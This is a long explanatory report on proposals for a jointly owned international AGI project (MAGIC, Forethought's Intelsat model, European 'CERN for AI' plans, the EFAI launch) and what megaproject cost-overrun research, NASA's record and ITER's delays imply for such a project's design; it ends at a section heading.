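# What troubled big-science projects teach about designing an international AGI project

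## What is an international AGI project, and who has proposed one?

An international AGI project would be a jointly owned organisation in which several governments build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together, instead of leaving the work to private companies or a single state. AGI is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful mental work people do. No such project exists, but since 2023 researchers and think tanks have published several designs for one. Most borrow a name or a model from an older international venture, usually CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory outside Geneva; ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that 35 nations are building in France; or Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network.

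Ventures like these have a long and mixed record, which provides some evidence of how delays, funding shortages or a dispute with a member would affect a joint AI project.

Definitions of AGI differ in how much they require. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, counts a system as AGI only if it can do essentially all economically useful human tasks, at any level of expertise, more cheaply than the people who do them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires only that a system do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, regardless of cost. It also mentions that a few people think AGI has already arrived.

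This is a practical problem for a treaty. A government that pays into a project to build AGI will want to know how far along it is, and two honest officials with different definitions could give estimates that differ by years. Under Forethought's draft treaty, an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when a system counts as AGI. The decision would matter a good deal because permanent arrangements would have to replace the treaty's interim ones within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner.

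In an international AGI project, several governments fund and meaningfully oversee the development of AGI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. That program would not qualify because it would be one government's project, even if allies lent it engineers. A company that takes money from foreign states doesn't qualify either if those states get shares but no say in the project. Nor does an inspectorate that checks other people's models but trains none of its own, though some people think an inspectorate is the better idea.

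A megaproject is a project that costs roughly a billion dollars or more, takes years and involves many public and private parties. An attempt at AGI would very likely qualify on cost alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) extrapolates the growth of training runs (the computations that produce a model) to a run in 2030 that is 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, in a data centre drawing five gigawatts, after cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Forethought expects the largest run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. Both estimates depend on developers continuing to make progress mainly by buying more computing power, and Belfield concedes that large algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for the institutions the paper discusses. Even if the estimates were a hundred times too high, the project would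 still cost more than a billion dollars.

### Four meanings of "CERN for AI"

The most common name for an international AGI project is "CERN for AI", but people use it for at least four different institutions. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, favours one version of the idea but criticises the label. His *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a "CERN for AI"* lists what the label leaves open: the project's goal, its member countries, how they would make decisions, whether it would start from scratch or build on existing companies, and whether it would replace other AI development or run beside it.

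In its most drastic form, an international AGI project would be the only legal developer of advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single secure facility that would do all the world's advanced AI research, with a global moratorium on such research elsewhere. They cite CERN and ITER as precedents for controlling a technology by concentrating the equipment in one place. The analogy is loose, because building other particle accelerators was never banned. *Taking control* (2023) contains a later version of this consortium, paired with a worldwide cap on the computing power anyone else may use for training.

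In Brussels, the phrase usually means a publicly funded competitor to the American and Chinese companies, which is a much milder idea. The fullest plan of this kind is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank there. *Building CERN for AI* proposes an institution that would improve Europe's competitiveness and security from the day it opens and could one day advance the world's most capable AI systems. The companies would carry on as before, some of them as partners and customers.

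Other writers envision a safety research laboratory. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" on the scale of ITER and CERN, with its own computing power and engineers, though it would not have to be intergovernmental. Agreements with AI companies would give it access to their advanced models, and its researchers would work out how to make such systems reliable and harder to misuse.

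The remaining meaning is a shared computing facility, which comes closest to what CERN does for physicists. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the possibility that countries could share the cost of a large computing cluster, and perhaps of the next generation of chip factories. The European Union already has a similar but smaller scheme, RAISE, to give scientists access to AI. Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind were among the first to pledge support, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026), and supporters can contribute computing time, models, data or training. The European Commission plans to expand RAISE in its next budget cycle, ERA Portal Austria (2025) reported.

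How much harm a troubled project would do depends heavily on which of these forms it takes. If a shared cluster opens three years late, researchers can rent computing time elsewhere. If a public competitor opens three years late, there may be nothing left to compete for. If a safety laboratory is late, companies carry on without its results. If the project is the only legal developer, a three-year delay holds up the whole frontier of the field. Some supporters would consider that delay a safety feature, but it would also give every member a reason to cheat that grows stronger each year.

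### The main proposals

In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought argues that Intelsat is a better model than CERN because AGI would be a general-purpose technology with mostly commercial uses, and so would resemble satellite communications more than particle physics or the atomic bomb. "Intelsat for AGI" would give other countries real influence over a few decisions and let the United States run the rest day to day.

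| Proposal | Aim | Members | Funding | Ban on other frontier development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Develop advanced AI as safely as possible in one secure facility | Open to all states; the US and China could champion it | Support from member states; no budget | Yes, worldwide, above a limit on training compute |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Develop AGI for everyone's benefit and prevent destructive uses | Nine founders: US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany; others may join | Members buy equity: US 52%, other founders 15%, 23% for later investors; 10% reserved for countries in good standing | Yes for members, unless the project approves; outsiders who train anyway lose AI-related trade |
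| European blueprint (Petropoulos and colleagues) | Pioneer trustworthy general-purpose AI and useful applications | EU and European Economic Area states, UK, Switzerland, Canada | €30–35 billion over three years from the EU, members and companies | None proposed |
| Merged civilian project (Brundage) | Secure the hardware, solve safety, scale up AI, then share it | US-led start with close allies; eventually all countries | Pooled computing power and other resources; amounts unspecified | Left open |

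The proposals differ most in the last column. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 operations per training run. Belfield puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, twenty times that limit. Forethought's limit is 10^27, and members could exceed it with the project's approval if they accepted oversight to verify that they were not training a system able to automate AI research to any serious degree. Brundage relies more on the project's lead over its rivals than on a ban. If the project pooled enough computing power and talent, smaller rivals could not catch up even by cutting every corner on safety, so the project could take its time. Whether competing with it would be illegal or merely frowned upon would depend on how far the coalition had progressed.

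Admitting more countries extends a project's reach but makes it harder to trust every member. A worldwide moratorium needs nearly every country with a large data centre, so Hausenloy and colleagues want early, believable promises that all nations can take part. They acknowledge that openness makes security harder, and they would let many countries into the moratorium but few people into the most sensitive research. Forethought proposes starting with a smaller group, made up of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance and countries that are essential to making advanced chips. It concedes that this group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible one. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes Washington would refuse, though China could join later. It also leaves out Taiwan, to make Chinese membership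 more likely. Brundage thinks the question of China cannot wait for long, given its strength in AI and Taiwan's place in the chip supply.

The proposals give little detail about funding. Of those in the table, only Petropoulos and colleagues name a total, about €25 billion of which they expect to be spent on data centres. They would also reserve at least a quarter of the institution's resources for foundational research, such as finding out how a model reaches its answers, because they expect money to shift towards work with quick results otherwise. Forethought proposes how to divide ownership but doesn't give a total budget. Eight founders would split 15% of the equity, under 2% each on average. Votes would be allocated by equity, with a higher threshold for major decisions.

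The proposals also differ on how a project would begin. Under Forethought's proposal, members would sign a treaty and then pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Brundage would have the partners increase their commitments in steps. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, another would match it, and the first would then go to 3%. Some promises would bind only once enough others had signed. Belfield's own proposal, a partnership between the United States, its allies and the AI companies, would also start small, with a pilot project whose results would guide further investment. It would bring in the remaining projects later and leave agreements with adversaries until last. Starting small gives members a chance to find out if they work badly together before they have spent much.

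Forethought's main argument for an international project over a purely American one is that shared control makes an AI-enabled dictatorship less likely. Pooled resources might also produce a longer lead over competitors, which would leave room to pause. Its argument for a joint project over regulated private companies is that a near-monopoly reduces racing. Forethought also lists considerable drawbacks. A joint project could be more bureaucratic, and so fall behind its competitors or make incompetent decisions about dangerous systems, and more participants mean more people who could leak its secrets. A monopoly also concentrates power and may innovate less. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* includes a related objection, that several separate bets on safety and security may pay off faster than one. Hausenloy and colleagues partly accept this objection and allow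 that a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories might work better than a single site.

All of these proposals come with caveats. Forethought calls its design a work in progress, "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", and does not currently intend to develop it further. Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside altogether. Brundage, asked whether a merged project would turn into a huge, ineffective bureaucracy, answers "It could be!" and says that before starting one, people should discuss how to wind it down gracefully. Past megaprojects are most useful for assessing this bureaucracy objection. Nobody has run a joint AGI project, but governments have been running slow, expensive, jointly owned technical projects for seventy years.

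### What exists in December 2026

The nearest thing to a joint frontier project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, gives the starting funding as more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and the German technology company Schwarz Digits, have initially committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries also plan to give EFAI's laboratory 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers for five years. GPUs are the chips on which developers train most AI models, and 100 million hours a year is the output of about 11,400 of them running continuously. By comparison, Petropoulos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that OpenAI and other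 private companies were building clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs.

EFAI is an open, non-profit research laboratory, not an exclusive AGI developer, and its founders have not asked anyone else to stop developing AGI. They want it to take on research that is too long-term for venture capital and too demanding for universities, keep talented people in Europe, and seed new companies. Of the four meanings of "CERN for AI", it best fits the public competitor, but its budget is roughly a thirtieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues thought a competitor would need.

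EFAI's planned legal form is a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, which lets EU member states pool resources for shared digital systems. Eight states have used one for education, according to the European Commission's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium launches today to strengthen digital sovereignty in education*. Petropoulos and colleagues had instead recommended a Joint Undertaking, an EU body for public-private research. They pointed out that EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for supercomputers, went from proposal to operation in ten months. They rejected a treaty organisation like the original CERN as too slow to set up. The Commission has promised to speed up the approvals for EFAI's consortium.

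Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* says EFAI is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* describes a very similar plan by France, Germany and the Commission for a non-profit frontier laboratory with public and private money, due to launch in the first quarter of 2026. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that this laboratory's funding, location and leadership were still undecided. If EFAI is the same venture under a new name, which seems likely, it launched at least eight months late. That delay is small by the standards of big science, and it happened before there was anything to build.

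The other new body is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before a large AI conference in Shanghai, where the organisation will be based. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. China, which proposed the organisation, says it is meant to promote international cooperation and global governance in AI. The organisation is not an AI developer either. Its members have agreed to cooperate on AI, a much lighter commitment than agreeing to build it together.

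### Three tests for any design

A design has to work even when the project is in trouble, whichever meaning of "CERN for AI" it starts from, and there are three points on which to test it.

One question is whether the project would still put safety first, by stopping or slowing dangerous work, when it was over budget, behind schedule and a rival was catching up. Hausenloy and colleagues promise that MAGIC would stop building a system if it could not prove the system safe, and would wait for new evidence. That promise is easy to make before anyone has spent any money. A member government needs to know who could order the project to stop, and who could overrule that order once the money had been spent.

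Another is whether managers report honestly, so that members learn the real cost, schedule and capabilities early enough to act on them. Managers of a late project have a strong incentive to describe it as nearly on time. Members of an AGI project could not check progress by inspecting a building, and without an agreed definition of the finished product, a manager would have unusual freedom to call the work 80% complete.

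The last is credible exit, meaning a right to withdraw that a member could realistically use, so that its threat to leave carries weight. Forethought would give all the founding members kill switches for the data centres and divide the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) among them, mainly to guard against the United States taking over. Leaving would be harder than blocking. A country that quit Intelsat for AGI and trained nothing large of its own could stay in good standing, but it would lose its influence over decisions and its assured right to buy the most advanced chips. If it quit to train its own frontier models without permission, it would lose all AI-related trade. New Zealand, for example, would be free to leave on those terms, but the losses would make it very hard to do so.

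## How often do very large projects miss their targets, and why?

Very large projects usually cost more, take longer or deliver less than their promoters promised, but the best-known figures on how often this happens should be interpreted carefully. Most of them come from Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford professor who has collected project results for more than two decades. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), Flyvbjerg reported that nine out of ten megaprojects have cost overruns. He calculates an overrun as the actual cost minus the estimated cost, as a percentage of the estimate, after adjusting for inflation. He normally uses the estimate that decision makers had when they chose to build.

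The nine-in-ten figure goes back to a sample of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, found that 86% of them cost more than estimated and that the average overrun was 28%. The projects cost $90 billion in total, an average of about $350 million, which is well short of a megaproject. None was a laboratory or a computer system. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors also reviewed published costs for several hundred other projects, including power plants, weapons and IT systems, and judged them at least as prone to overruns, but gave no comparable statistics.

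Flyvbjerg's later, much larger database covers more than 16,000 projects from over 20 fields and 136 countries, going back to 1910, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review of his 2023 book with the journalist Dan Gardner. Of these projects, 91.5% went over budget, over schedule or both. The other 8.5% met both targets, and only 0.5% also delivered the benefits their promoters had promised, according to Thought Economics' *Only 8.5% of projects meet or exceed their time and budget*. Gardner says in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023) that just under half of the projects came in on budget. This is hard to reconcile with nine in ten going over. The mix of projects is probably part of the reason, since IT projects, as the next figures show, finish on budget far more often than railways do.

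The 2014 paper also claims that only about one megaproject in a thousand succeeds on cost, schedule and benefits together. Flyvbjerg got this figure by taking a success rate of one in ten for each target and multiplying the three, and he repeated the calculation three years later in the introduction to a handbook on megaprojects. The method works only if the targets are independent, meaning that projects on budget are no more likely than others to be on time. But late projects tend to be expensive, and the 2014 paper itself cites a finding that each extra year of construction goes with an overrun about 4.6 percentage points higher. The three rates alone are compatible with any combined success rate from zero, if no project hits all three targets, to one in ten, if the same tenth of projects hits all of them.

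The later database gives the combined rate directly, so the multiplication is unnecessary. The rate is 0.5%, or five projects in a thousand, which is still dismal. But the standard is strict, since a railway that attracted 97% of its forecast passengers would presumably count as a failure. A government deciding whether to join a project needs to know how badly projects miss their targets as well as how often.

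### Why the average overrun misleads

Most of the transport projects in the 2002 sample overran, usually by a moderate amount. IT projects follow a different pattern. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects that companies and US federal agencies completed between 2002 and 2014, of which 4,677 had usable cost ratios. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, and underruns were about as common as overruns. But on average, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates, because a small number cost many times more than planned. The most extreme was a minor software job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

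Statisticians call a distribution like this fat-tailed, which means that extreme results are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors fitted a curve called a power law to the 495 projects that cost more than twice their estimates. Under their fit, the chance that one of these projects costs more than *x* times its estimate is (*x*/2)^−1.3. So 41% of the projects that double in cost go on to cost more than four times the estimate, and 41% of those cost more than eight times. With a bell curve, the percentage that goes on to double again would fall quickly towards zero.

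The same formula implies that the average project in this tail costs nearly nine times its estimate. The tail contains about a tenth of the sample and accounts for almost all of the gap between the median and the mean. A planner who adds the average overrun of 80% to an IT budget therefore adds too much for most projects and far too little for those in the tail.

Fat tails also make the average unstable, since one more disaster can shift it. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) found a mean overrun of 27% among 1,471 IT projects, a third of what the larger sample later showed. One in six of those projects was an outlier, and the outliers overran by 200% on average. In the 16,000-project database, according to strategy+business, 18% of IT projects overran by more than 50%, and those projects overran by 447% on average. That would put the average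 for all IT projects at 80% even if every other one finished exactly on budget.

Most of these IT projects were small, with a median budget of $0.7 million, so the figures are weak evidence about a project a thousand times larger. The sample probably understates the problem. Only 29 of the 367 companies that the researchers approached agreed to supply data, and these may have been better managed than the rest. The sample also leaves out cancelled projects.

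*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) has the broadest comparison for physical infrastructure, covering 2,062 public investments made between 1927 and 2013. The table gives the study's averages, along with those for the IT projects. The benefit figures come from smaller samples and mostly cover the first year of operation.

| Project type | Projects with cost data | Average cost overrun | Average benefits against forecast |
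|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 243 | 96% | −11% |
| Rail | 264 | 40% | −34% |
| Tunnels | 48 | 36% | −19% |
| Power plants | 100 | 36% | −6% |
| Buildings | 24 | 36% | −1% |
| Bridges | 49 | 32% | −4% |
| Roads | 869 | 24% | −4% |
| IT systems | 4,677 | 80% (median 0%) | not measured |

Flyvbjerg and Bester give 85% as the average for dams in their text, which doesn't match their table, but dams have the worst average either way. The power plants are of mixed types. Nuclear construction has a particularly bad reputation, and strategy+business lists it with IT among the worst kinds of megaproject. The infrastructure results also have a fat tail, so these averages need the same caution as the IT figure.

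### NASA's record

Space missions resemble frontier research more than motorways do, and NASA's costs are unusually well documented. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, assesses NASA's major projects every year. GAO's *NASA* (2026) includes 18 projects in development, when engineers build and test the hardware. Their original development budgets totalled $28.7 billion. Together they have overrun by $4.7 billion, or 16%, and accumulated 14 years of delay.

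Orion, the capsule that carried astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, accounts for 73% of the total overrun. It cost 51% more than its original development budget and flew three years late. Without it, the combined overrun would be about 6%. Eleven of the 18 projects are at or below budget, and a twelfth is over by $0.1 million. Since 2009, most projects that finished development have also avoided large overruns, but three of the 53 in GAO's *NASA* (2025) produced almost half of the combined overrun.

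For some projects, the lack of a reported overrun is weak evidence of good cost control. Two of the 18 projects had set their budgets too recently to have exceeded them. NASA had reported no overrun on Mobile Launcher 2, a launch tower, but GAO calculated that the contractor's costs could have exceeded the budget by over $100 million if NASA had not halted construction in February. Next year's total will fall sharply even if no other project improves, because Orion has flown and will drop off the list.

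International partnership can also expose a project to problems in a partner's other work. NISAR, a radar satellite that NASA built with the Indian space agency, waited three extra months for launch in 2025 because an Indian rocket had failed on an unrelated mission. Investigators had to make sure that NISAR's rocket didn't have the same fault. NASA could not have prevented this wait through its work on the satellite, though it was a small part of NISAR's total delay of almost three years.

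The most troubled science projects are much closer to Orion than to the median NASA mission. The James Webb Space Telescope went 450% over budget, according to strategy+business. ITER has also overrun badly, and the estimates for the Superconducting Super Collider, an American particle accelerator, kept rising until Congress cancelled it in 1993. These cases show how expensive a failure can be, but they are a poor guide to how often science projects fail, because they are famous partly for having gone wrong.

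### Which estimate should count?

NASA sets a project's official baseline after engineers have finished the preliminary design and developed the main technologies. The baseline also includes reserves that headquarters can hold back from the project's managers. A dam's promoters, by contrast, may have only a rough plan when a government decides to build it. This difference could explain much of the gap between NASA's overruns and those in the table.

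Researchers have long disputed how to measure cost overruns. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction costs, object to Flyvbjerg's practice of measuring from the decision to build. The argument for their view is that early estimates are rough. Engineers refine the design, measure quantities and collect prices before anyone signs a construction contract, so the difference between the first figure and the last partly reflects what they learned in between. The project may also change. The planners of Los Angeles's Blue Line light railway, for example, added safer crossings, better pavements and new fences after the original estimate, so the first budget and the final bill covered different work.

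Flyvbjerg and colleagues had answered earlier versions of both points in 2002. Legislators decide using the estimate they have at the time, so whether they choose well depends on its accuracy, and a better estimate two years later doesn't help them. On changes of scope, they argued that promoters often leave out safety measures, environmental work and geological risks on purpose, then add them once the project is under way. If so, the additions are part of the underestimate. The argument has since become bad-tempered. Flyvbjerg and Bester call studies "junk science" if they mix estimates from different stages or drop outliers without good reason.

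Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui's objection matters for judging contractors and engineers, who should not be blamed for a politician's early guess. For a government considering a joint project, Flyvbjerg's baseline is the right one, because the government commits itself when it signs. The choice of baseline can completely change the measured overrun. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) gives separate results for three planning stages, and at the last of them the median project finished about 1% under its estimate. Someone who measured only from that stage would correctly conclude that Hong Kong's engineers forecast very well by then, but would miss any errors in the earlier estimates.

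### Why are the estimates too low?

In the 2002 transport sample, forecasters guessed costs too low six times as often as too high, and their estimates were no better at the end of a 70-year period than at the beginning. Honest mistakes alone would not produce this pattern, so something else must be pushing the estimates down. Forecasters who simply had poor data would guess too high about as often as too low, and they would improve with practice.

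Optimism bias is the most charitable possible explanation, because it doesn't require anyone to lie. Planners imagine the steps going well and give too little weight to what could interrupt them. In 2002 Flyvbjerg and his co-authors doubted that optimism could be the main cause, because they thought it implausible that a whole profession would fool itself for seven decades without learning.

They preferred the blunter explanation that promoters deliberately underestimate costs to get projects approved. Cities compete for limited national grants, construction firms want the work, and few people are penalized for forecasting costs too low. The best direct evidence came from Martin Wachs, who interviewed American transit planners. Many told him they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors, and one had repeatedly cut the cost estimates and raised the passenger numbers for a local politician.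 Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, later wrote of civic projects that "the first budget is really just a down payment". Still, Wachs studied a small number of cases and conceded that most of his evidence was circumstantial, and a statistical bias in the estimates doesn't prove that the estimators intended it.

A third possible cause is selection, which can produce overruns even when planners are neither optimistic nor lying. Suppose five cities each plan a metro line that will cost €10 billion, and their engineers honestly estimate €8, €9, €10, €11 and €12 billion. The estimates are right on average, but a ministry that funds the cheapest proposal will pick the €8 billion line and get a 25% overrun. In Flyvbjerg's harsher version, which he calls "survival of the unfittest", the projects that look best on paper win approval, and they tend to be the ones with the largest errors.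 Flyvbjerg and Bester accept that selection could bias their data even if every estimate were honest, since unbuilt projects have no final cost.

This weakens the 2002 argument that forecasters were lying. Like deception, selection pushes overruns in one direction, and its effect doesn't fade as forecasters gain experience, so long as their estimates still differ and the lowest ones win. Flyvbjerg's own emphasis has also shifted. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), which he co-wrote, treats optimism and deception as two models that both explain failures, and his 2021 paper with Bester explains its findings mainly through behavioural science. The evidence for a systematic bias is strong, but how much of the bias is deliberate remains uncertain.

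None of these explanations accounts very well for the extreme cases, where a project costs five or ten times its estimate. For IT, Flyvbjerg and colleagues blame the connections between components. If ten parts depend on a faulty one, engineers who fix the fault may have to alter all ten, and each alteration can cause trouble elsewhere. The researchers simulated such systems and got chain reactions large enough to cause substantial overruns. The simulation shows that the mechanism could produce the pattern, though not that it did so in the projects they studied.

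The causes call for different remedies. Better forecasting helps planners who are too optimistic, but a dishonest promoter can manipulate a new method as easily as the old one. Penalties may deter dishonest promoters but don't help sincere ones forecast better. The funder has to correct for selection by treating the most attractive bid with extra suspicion. For governments choosing between rival plans for a joint AI project, that means the plan with the lowest price and the earliest date, since it is the most likely to have got both wrong.

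### The hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman defended underestimation in *Development Projects Observed* (1967). He argued that planners underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ability to solve them. They would never start if they saw the difficulties clearly, but once they have started, necessity brings out their creativity. Hirschman called this the "hiding hand". Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, point out that the first half of the idea is close to the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. Hirschman added the claim that the planners' creativity then leads to a good outcome.

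If he was right, projects that overrun on cost should also tend to exceed their forecast benefits, by a similar or larger margin. Some do. Denmark's Great Belt road bridge cost 45% more than planned, but its benefits were 90% above forecast. In Flyvbjerg and Bester's data, however, extra benefits did not make up for the extra cost in 80% of projects. They also checked whether a few great successes might outweigh the many disappointments, as they can for an investor in start-ups, but the losses were larger.

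Hirschman studied only 11 projects, and admitted to a colleague that he had deliberately emphasised unexpected successes. When Flyvbjerg published an earlier version of his test, Philipp Lepenies, Graham Room and Lavagnon Ika wrote critical comments in *World Development*. Flyvbjerg replied in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018) that he had asked whether the hiding hand is typical, as Hirschman claimed, and that overruns combined with disappointing benefits are the norm. By his account, one of the commentators agreed with his criticism of how Hirschman chose cases.

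The weak point in Flyvbjerg's test is how he measures benefits. Only 327 of the 2,062 investments had data on both costs and benefits, and the benefits were mostly first-year results, such as the number of passengers on a new line. Critics object that this misses wider effects on development. Flyvbjerg and Bester reply that such effects should be roughly proportional to traffic, and that projects that disappoint in the first year usually keep disappointing. This reply is reasonable for a railway but much less convincing for a research laboratory, whose most valuable result may come decades later and be something nobody forecast. So the test refutes the hiding hand as a general rule for infrastructure, but leaves the question more open for science.

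A deceptive estimate harms someone even when the project succeeds. Flyvbjerg's example is the Sydney Opera House, which cost 15 times its estimate. Australians are glad to have it, but its architect, Jørn Utzon, left during construction after a bitter controversy and never designed another building of comparable fame. In a joint project, members who believed the first estimate would be harmed in a similar way, because they would have joined on false terms and would find out only after they had paid.

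### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg's main remedy is reference class forecasting, which means estimating a project's cost or duration from the results of similar finished projects. Planners normally take an "inside view", listing the tasks and adding up the time and money each will need. That leaves out problems they haven't thought of. When they take the "outside view", they ignore the details and look at how much similar projects overran. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes its first practical use, for large transport projects.

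The method has three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects similar to the new one, large enough to give meaningful statistics.
2. Work out the distribution of their overruns: how many were under 10%, under 20% and so on.
3. Decide how much risk of an overrun is acceptable, and raise the new estimate by the amount that would have kept that share of past projects within budget.

This increase is called an uplift. In a subway example from *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), investors who would accept only a 10% risk of overrun would have to add 68% to the estimate. Planners can then adjust the uplift if their project is safer or riskier than others in its class. This adjustment is the step where planners can most easily become too optimistic again, so *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for a Canadian inquiry into a hydroelectric scheme,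 recommends adjusting only on hard evidence.

Hong Kong's roadworks show how this works in practice. The government moves a project through three categories, from C at the earliest stage to A at the last. For a 20% risk of overrun, the uplifts in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* are:

| Planning stage | Uplift to cost | Uplift to time |
|---|---|---|
| Category C | 44% | 75% |
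| Category B | 34% | 53% |
| Category A | 14% | 26% |

If engineers expect a road to cost HK$1 billion and take four years, the government should budget HK$1.44 billion and seven years when the project enters Category C. If the estimate is the same when the project enters Category A, the government should budget HK$1.14 billion and about five years. In either case, one project in five would still exceed the larger budget. In percentage terms, much more is added to the schedule than to the budget, which matters for any project whose value depends on finishing before someone else.

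Evidence that reference class forecasting improves forecasts is encouraging but thin. Flyvbjerg and Bester cite a test by Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke, who compared several techniques on data from real projects and found that reference class forecasting performed best for both cost and time. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that the American Planning Association endorsed the method in April 2005, but planners had barely begun to use it by then, so the endorsement is weak evidence. Flyvbjerg's *Introduction* (2017) credits Norway's quality-assurance programme for large public projects with better results, but the programme is broader than this technique. Much of the case for reference class forecasting also comes from Flyvbjerg and his collaborators.

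A project can also meet its budget because the budget was made bigger. Reference class forecasting doesn't make a project cheaper, and contractors who know about a 44% reserve may find ways to spend it. But a better forecast can stop a government from approving a project that it would have rejected at the true price.

### Which class would a frontier AI project belong to?

The method depends on having a suitable reference class, but nobody has finished a joint AGI project. At least three substitutes are plausible, and they give very different forecasts.

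IT projects are the obvious comparison. A frontier model depends on chips, networks, training software and data that all have to work together, and Flyvbjerg and his co-authors blame this kind of interdependence for extreme overruns. On this view, the project has a good chance of finishing near its budget and perhaps a one-in-ten chance of costing more than double. The members should worry mainly about an extreme overrun, which adding an average overrun to the budget would not cover.

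Nuclear construction is a more pessimistic comparison. A joint AGI project might resemble a nuclear plant, as a huge, complicated installation under strict safety and security rules with few earlier examples to learn from. But *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) warns that reference class forecasting does not apply to nuclear plants whose designs are radically different from earlier ones. A first attempt at AGI would have the same problem, so the nuclear record may be a good reason to expect trouble, but it can't supply a reliable percentage.

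Modular construction is the optimistic comparison for an AGI project. According to strategy+business, Flyvbjerg and Gardner advise builders to divide large projects into small units and repeat them, because builders learn from each repetition. Data centres suit this approach, since they consist largely of identical racks of servers in similar halls. If the first hall is late, builders can correct their mistakes in the second. Researchers can also start using finished halls while work on the others continues. Roads, which also repeat a familiar product, have the lowest average overrun in the table above, at 24%.

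A real project would probably need more than one reference class. The European blueprint by Petropoulos and colleagues, for example, budgets €25 billion for data centres. They would cost €31 billion if they overran by the same percentage as the average road, and €49 billion if they overran by the same percentage as the average dam. The other €5–10 billion, for research and everything else, is closer to an IT project. It would most likely stay near its budget, but if it fell in the tail of the cost distribution, it would cost €43–87 billion on average, so the smaller part of the budget carries the risk of a larger overrun.

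A group of governments would refuse to pay more long before a research budget grew ninefold, and the overrun would turn into a delay or a weaker system than promised. Cost figures alone would not reveal this, because a laboratory with a fixed annual budget can report that it is on budget every year while falling further behind its technical goals.

The choice of class also gives promoters another chance to be optimistic. They could present the whole project as a data centre, the part people know how to build, and apply a modest uplift to everything. Or they could insist that no past project is relevant because AGI is unlike anything before it. Flyvbjerg calls the second "uniqueness bias" and counts it among the reasons planners fail to learn from other projects. Members could guard against both by asking for separate forecasts for construction and research, from people with no stake in whether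 the project goes ahead. An honest forecast for the research would be a very wide range.

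## Why did ITER fall so far behind schedule?

ITER is being built at Cadarache in southern France to test whether fusion, the process that powers the sun, could generate electricity. Its 35 nations count as seven members because the European countries joined as a bloc. The other six members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The machine is a tokamak, a hollow steel ring in which magnets hold heavy hydrogen away from the walls while heaters raise it to about 150 million °C. If ITER works, the fusion reactions will release ten times as much power as the heaters put in.

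When the members signed ITER's founding agreement in November 2006, they expected to switch the machine on in 2016. They now expect to do so in 2034. Nobody has built a reactor like this before, so some delay was likely under any management. But the members also divided the work in a way that made ordinary problems slow and expensive to fix.

### How the members divided the work

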